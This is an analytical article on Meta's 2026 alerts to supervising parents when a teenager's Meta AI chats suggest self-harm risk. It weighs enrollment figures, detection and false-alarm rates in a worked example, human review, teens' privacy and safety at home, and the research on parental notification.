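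In May, Meta announced in *New Supervision Tools Give Parents Insights Into Their Teen’s Algorithm and More* (2026) that the number of US teenagers enrolled in supervision on Instagram had more than doubled since the previous year, but it gave no starting figure. If 4% of teenagers had a supervising parent in 2025, the share would now be above 8%. If 12% did, it would be above 24%.

Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, could not recall in court in August whether Meta had ever disclosed the percentage of teen accounts with parental controls turned on, according to eNCA's *Instagram chief admits touting teen safety tool* (2026). His testimony also showed that a percentage can mislead when it covers only the people who use a feature. In 2021 Meta advertised that more than 90% of teenagers who set reminders to take a break kept them on, but adoption of the reminders was 1.8%, according to internal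 documents.

Meta's other figures don't show what share of teens are supervised either. The company has enrolled hundreds of millions of teenagers in Teen Accounts since 2024, according to Meta's *New AI-Powered Age Assurance Measures to Place Teens in Age-Appropriate Experiences*. Responding to a critical report on Instagram's safety tools, it said that "millions of parents and teens" were using them, as quoted in Value The Markets' *Instagram's 'deliberate design choices' make it unsafe for teens despite Meta promises*. Together, the figures suggest that the share is small, but "millions" could mean three million or ninety million, and it included users of tools other than supervision.

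Take-up is low partly because supervision is optional. Francesco Fogu, a design director at Instagram, conceded in the same trial that Meta knew fewer people would use its break reminders and night-time silencing of notifications if it didn't turn them on by default. Meta can't turn on supervision the same way, because a parent has to take part. But it already enrolls users aged 10 to 12 in supervision automatically on Meta Horizon, its virtual reality platform, according to its guidance for families. It could also require supervision for 13-year-olds on Instagram, though this would shut out any whose parents refused or couldn't be found.

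When Meta announced its search alerts in February, Josh Golin of Fairplay objected that children need protection whether or not their parents enroll (Ortutay, 2026).

Meta has made some effort to get more families to use its supervision tools. Since May, a parent has been able to send one invitation that covers Instagram, Facebook, Messenger and Horizon, and in the August settlement Meta promised to encourage parents to set up supervision. Neither step is likely to persuade a parent who has never heard of the tools or a teenager who doesn't want to accept the invitation.

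### A worked example with assumed numbers

Every number in this example is an assumption. Suppose 1,000,000 teenagers use Meta AI, and 10% of them, or 100,000, have a supervising parent. Suppose also that in a given month, 1% of teenagers in both the supervised and unsupervised groups have a conversation that points to a real risk. Then 10,000 teenagers are at risk, and 1,000 of them are supervised.

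Suppose the software catches 80% of the teenagers at risk and wrongly flags 0.5% of the others. Among those under supervision, it would produce:

- 1,000 × 80% = 800 correct flags
- 99,000 × 0.5% = 495 mistaken flags

Of the 1,295 flags, 800 (62%) are correct, a respectable result for software looking for something uncommon. But those 800 teenagers are only 8% of the 10,000 at risk.

Human review changes the share of alerts that are correct much more than the share of at-risk teenagers reached. If reviewers dismissed 80% of the mistaken flags and accidentally dismissed 5% of the correct ones, parents would receive 760 correct alerts and 99 mistaken ones, so 88% of alerts would be correct. The share of at-risk teenagers reached would fall slightly, to 7.6%, because reviewers can discard flags but cannot add any.

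| Assumptions | Correct alerts | Mistaken alerts | Share of alerts that are correct | Share of at-risk teenagers reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% supervised, no human review | 800 | 495 | 62% | 8% |
| 10% supervised, with review | 760 | 99 | 88% | 7.6% |
| 10% supervised, with review, and software that catches 95% | 903 | 99 | 90% | 9% |
| 20% supervised, with review | 1,520 | 198 | 88% | 15.2% |
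| 50% supervised, with review | 3,800 | 495 | 88% | 38% |

Meta would reach far more teenagers by enrolling more families than by improving its detector. Doubling enrollment would double the number of teenagers reached, but even a perfect detector could reach no more than 10% of those at risk while only 10% have a supervising parent.

The 62% figure depends on how common real risk is. If only 0.1% of teenagers had a risky conversation in a month, the software would produce 80 correct flags and about 500 mistaken ones, so only 14% of flags would be correct. A 0.5% chance of a mistaken flag each month becomes a nearly 6% chance of at least one over a year, if each month is independent. Under the assumptions above, human review would cut the yearly chance of a mistaken alert to about 1.2%.

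The example also optimistically assumes that every risky conversation takes place in an app and account that the alerts cover. If only 70% do, the 760 correct alerts fall to 532. If two-thirds of the parents who receive them respond in a way that helps, about 355 of the original 10,000 teenagers benefit.

It also assumes that teenagers under supervision are at the same risk as everyone else. They may be at higher risk, if worried parents are the ones who set up supervision. But supervision may appeal mostly to parents who are already closely involved in their children's lives, in which case the teenagers with the least support at home would be the least likely to have a parent alerted. Meta could find out which is true by comparing how often its software detects risk in the two groups, provided it runs the software on both.

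### Detection and delay

The assumed 80% detection rate may be too high. Common Sense Media found in 2025 that Meta AI missed even clear signs of a crisis, and chatbots still struggled later that year when testers scattered hints over a long conversation. The alerts depend on separate software, so those failures aren't a direct measure of its accuracy, but it has to detect the same kinds of hints. It will also need regular updates because teenagers' slang changes quickly.

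The New Mexico case gives some idea of what happens when Meta sends reports that nobody has checked. US platforms report suspected child sexual exploitation to a national clearinghouse, which passes the reports to police. The commander of the state's internet crimes unit testified that most of Meta's reports were "junk tips". About 75% of them required officers to get a warrant because no one at Meta had reviewed the contents first. The judge ordered Meta to have a person check reports of new abuse images before sending them.

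That was a different system with a different purpose, but it supports Meta's decision to review flagged chats. A useless report wastes a police unit's time, while a mistaken alert may lead a parent to spend the night watching a child who is fine. Meta has kept the option of dropping the review later, which would increase the number of mistaken alerts fivefold in the worked example.

Speed is harder to judge because Meta has set no deadline. For comparison, the New Mexico judge gave the company 48 hours to have a person review users' reports of child sexual exploitation. A 48-hour wait would be much too long for a teenager who has told Meta AI she plans to hurt herself that night.

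### Frightened and unprepared parents

Suicide prevention specialists were among the critics of the February search alerts. Andy Burrows of the Molly Rose Foundation called the announcement clumsy and "fraught with risk", according to DESIblitz, and said it "passes the buck to parents". He also cited the charity's September 2025 research, which found that Instagram still recommended material about depression, suicide and self-harm to vulnerable young people. Meta disputed that research. Leanda Barrington-Leach, head of the children's rights group 5Rights Foundation, wanted Meta to make its systems suitable for children by design and by default.

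Burrows was talking about search alerts. Meta designed the chat alerts with more care, since a person reviews each flagged chat and a conversation gives more context than a few search terms. But his point about passing responsibility to parents applies just as much to the chat alerts, because Meta sends the parent some expert advice and the parent then has to manage the situation.

Meta reviews flagged chats partly to spare parents needless distress. It has not published the advice that accompanies an alert, so it is hard to tell whether a frightened parent could use it. At a minimum, the advice should tell parents that asking about suicide is safe, because many people fear that the question will plant the idea. Gould and colleagues tested this in *Evaluating Iatrogenic Risk of Youth Suicide Screening Programs* (2005), a randomized trial with 2,342 students in six New York high schools. Students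 who answered questions about suicide were no more distressed or suicidal afterward than those who did not.

The strongest evidence that informed adults can protect suicidal teenagers comes from a program that gave the adults far more help than an alert does. *Association of the Youth-Nominated Support Team Intervention for Suicidal Adolescents With 11- to 14-Year Mortality Outcomes* (King, Arango and colleagues, 2019) reports on a trial of 448 teenagers who had been in a psychiatric hospital for suicidal thoughts or attempts. Half of them chose a few caring adults, who received training and then weekly phone calls for three months. Between 11 and 14 years later, two people in that group had died of any cause, compared with 13 in the group that received only the usual care.

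Fifteen deaths are too few for a precise estimate, but the difference is striking. Unlike with Meta's alerts, the teenagers in the program picked the adults, and professionals coached those adults for months. Meta allows only one supervising parent per teenager, so a teenager with divorced parents can't have alerts sent to both, and she can't name an aunt or a teacher.

Parents who receive an alert may also find that no professional is available to help. Kimothi Cain, a child psychiatrist in New Mexico, testified that providers there were "drowning" and that children in crisis slept in emergency room hallways while they waited for a psychiatric bed.

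### Teenagers who stop confiding

If teenagers expect Meta to contact their parents, some will stop telling Meta AI about self-harm. They would lose more if the chatbot had been directing them to a crisis line than if it had been answering badly. Meta would also have fewer conversations in which its software could detect a problem.

No study appears to have measured this effect for chatbots, but doctors have faced the same problem for decades. In *Influence of Physician Confidentiality Assurances on Adolescents' Willingness to Disclose Information and Seek Future Health Care* (1997), Ford, Millstein and colleagues had 562 high school students listen to a recording of a doctor's appointment. In one version the doctor promised complete confidentiality. In another the doctor promised it with exceptions, and in a third the doctor didn't mention it. The students then said whether they would return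 to that doctor:

- 72% would return after an unconditional promise.
- 62% would return after a promise with exceptions.
- 53% would return if the doctor had not mentioned confidentiality.

The doctor lost some patients by mentioning the exceptions, but fewer than by saying nothing. This suggests that Meta should tell teenagers plainly, before they confide anything, when it will contact a parent and what it will keep private. Meta has not said whether it does this for the chat alerts. A teenager might confide more at first in a chatbot that assures her of complete privacy, as Meta AI did with one tester in 2025, but after an alert she would have good reason never to trust it again.

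*Effect of Mandatory Parental Notification on Adolescent Girls' Use of Sexual Health Services* (Reddy, Fleming and Swain, 2002) found a larger deterrent effect in a different setting. Of 950 girls under 18 surveyed at Planned Parenthood clinics in Wisconsin, 59% said they would stop using at least some of the clinics' sexual health services, or delay testing or treatment for infections, if the clinics had to tell their parents they were seeking prescribed contraceptives. Meta's alerts should deter fewer teenagers, because Meta contacts parents only about possible danger, not routine care. Both studies asked young people what they would do, which may differ from what they actually do.

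A teenager who objects to the alerts can end supervision at any time. Meta notifies the parent immediately, but the parent learns only that supervision has stopped. The teenager can also keep supervision on and talk to a different chatbot. Meta made a similar argument about time limits in August, when it warned that teenagers move to another app if one restricts them.

### Teenagers who are not safe at home

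The most serious objection concerns teenagers whose parents contribute to their distress. The New Mexico judgment cites the state health department's conclusion that abuse and neglect raise the risk of mental health problems. Teenagers who talk to a chatbot about suicide are therefore more likely than others to come from homes where an alert could make things worse.

Teenagers who are not out to their families face a related danger. In *Family Rejection as a Predictor of Negative Health Outcomes in White and Latino Lesbian, Gay, and Bisexual Young Adults* (2009), Ryan, Huebner and colleagues surveyed 224 people aged 21 to 25. Those who reported high levels of family rejection during adolescence were about eight times as likely to report a suicide attempt as those who reported little or none. The survey can't prove that rejection caused the attempts, but a parent's reaction matters a great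 deal to these teenagers.

Meta's alert offers some protection to teenagers who aren't out to their parents, because it leaves out what they wrote. A father would learn that his son may be at risk, but not that the son had told Meta AI he was gay. The father would almost certainly ask what was wrong, though, and a son who isn't ready to tell him would have to come out or invent another reason.

Meta has not described any exception for teenagers who are unsafe at home. Its reviewers could make one, for example when a girl writes that her father hits her. But Meta's only published instruction for doubtful cases is to send the alert. If reviewers follow it whenever they are in doubt, they will also send alerts when they can't tell whether the parent is dangerous. A separate rule for signs of abuse would be better, under which alerts go to a crisis service or child protection agency instead of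 the parent.

Correct alerts can do more good than harm overall even if some parents respond badly. Let *g* be the share of parents who respond well to a correct alert, *B* the benefit of a good response and *D* the harm of a bad one. The good outweighs the harm when *g* × *B* is greater than (1 − *g*) × *D*, or when *g* is greater than *D* / (*B* + *D*). If a bad response does three times as much harm as a good one does good, more than 75% of parents need to respond well. Most parents probably do, so the alerts may well pass this test. But the benefits and harms fall on different teenagers, and a girl whose father beats her isn't helped by a good average, so an exception would be worth having even if the alerts work for nearly everyone else.

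### Strangers who read the chats

Reviewers working for Meta read the conversation, which parents never see. In the worked example, they would read the chats of 1,295 teenagers each month, including 495 who were not at risk. Some would have written a short story or asked a question for a friend. Others might have disclosed something they had never told anyone.

Meta could avoid this by removing the reviewers, but then all 495 mistaken flags would reach parents. Most teenagers would probably rather have a stranger read a harmless chat than have their mother receive a false warning about suicide. Still, Meta could make the reading more acceptable by disclosing who the reviewers are, showing them only the relevant part of a conversation, limiting how long it keeps the text, and promising not to use it for anything else. Meta's announcement of the alerts contains none of these assurances.

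ConnectSafely praised a balance that fairly describes what parents receive, but the group doesn't address the reviewers' access beyond mentioning a "careful review process".

### The case for telling parents

Parents often do not know that their child is thinking about suicide. *Parent-Adolescent Agreement About Adolescents' Suicidal Thoughts* (Jones, Boyd and colleagues, 2019) compared the answers of 5,137 adolescents with those of a parent or other caregiver. When an adolescent reported having thought about killing themselves, the adult did not know in half of cases.

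The best argument for the alerts is that a parent who knows a teenager is at risk can stay with them, remove dangers from the home and arrange treatment, none of which a chatbot can do. Therapists usually keep what teenagers tell them confidential, but they too tell parents when they believe a patient is in serious danger. Meta's reviewers know far less about the teenager than a therapist would, but a company that has evidence of danger and tells nobody would be hard to defend.

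The number of young people who might be affected is also growing. RAND's *Teens Are Turning to Chatbots for Mental Health Help* (2026) cites a JAMA Pediatrics study which found that roughly one in five had asked a chatbot for mental health advice, up from one in eight a year earlier. Many may be asking about stress or sleep, but even a small proportion at risk of suicide would be a large number of teenagers.

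Fairplay did not consider the July alerts an adequate response to that risk. In its *Statement on Meta AI Teen Self-Harm Alerts to Supervising Parents* (2026), the group argued that a company serious about preventing suicide would stop designing chatbots "to maximize engagement through compulsive use and toxic emotional attachment". This argument mainly concerns what else Meta should do. Suicidal teenagers would still sometimes talk to a less engaging chatbot, and Meta would still have to decide whom to tell.

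ConnectSafely, which supports the alerts, wrote that "no technology can replace caring adults". Critics would agree, but they doubt that the parent who receives an alert is always a caring adult.

### No study of these alerts yet

No independent study appears to have tested whether Meta's alerts help or harm teenagers, and Meta has published no evaluation of its own. This is true even of the search alerts, which started in March 2026. The studies of clinics, schools and hospitals are useful guides, but none involved a technology company contacting a parent about a chat.

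Meta launched the chat alerts in four countries and promised them elsewhere by the end of the year, so it could use its own records to compare teenagers in countries with and without alerts over the same months. If teenagers under supervision mentioned self-harm less often once alerts began, while other teenagers did not, that would suggest the alerts were discouraging them from confiding. Meta could also count how many teenagers end supervision in the week after an alert, and ask parents whether the warning was accurate and what they did next.

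Measuring whether the alerts prevent suicide would be much harder, because deaths are rare and most would not appear in Meta's data. The August settlement may eventually help outsiders study such questions. It creates an independent research foundation, and Meta will give it data from users who consent. Meta has not said whether the data will include chatbot conversations or alert records.
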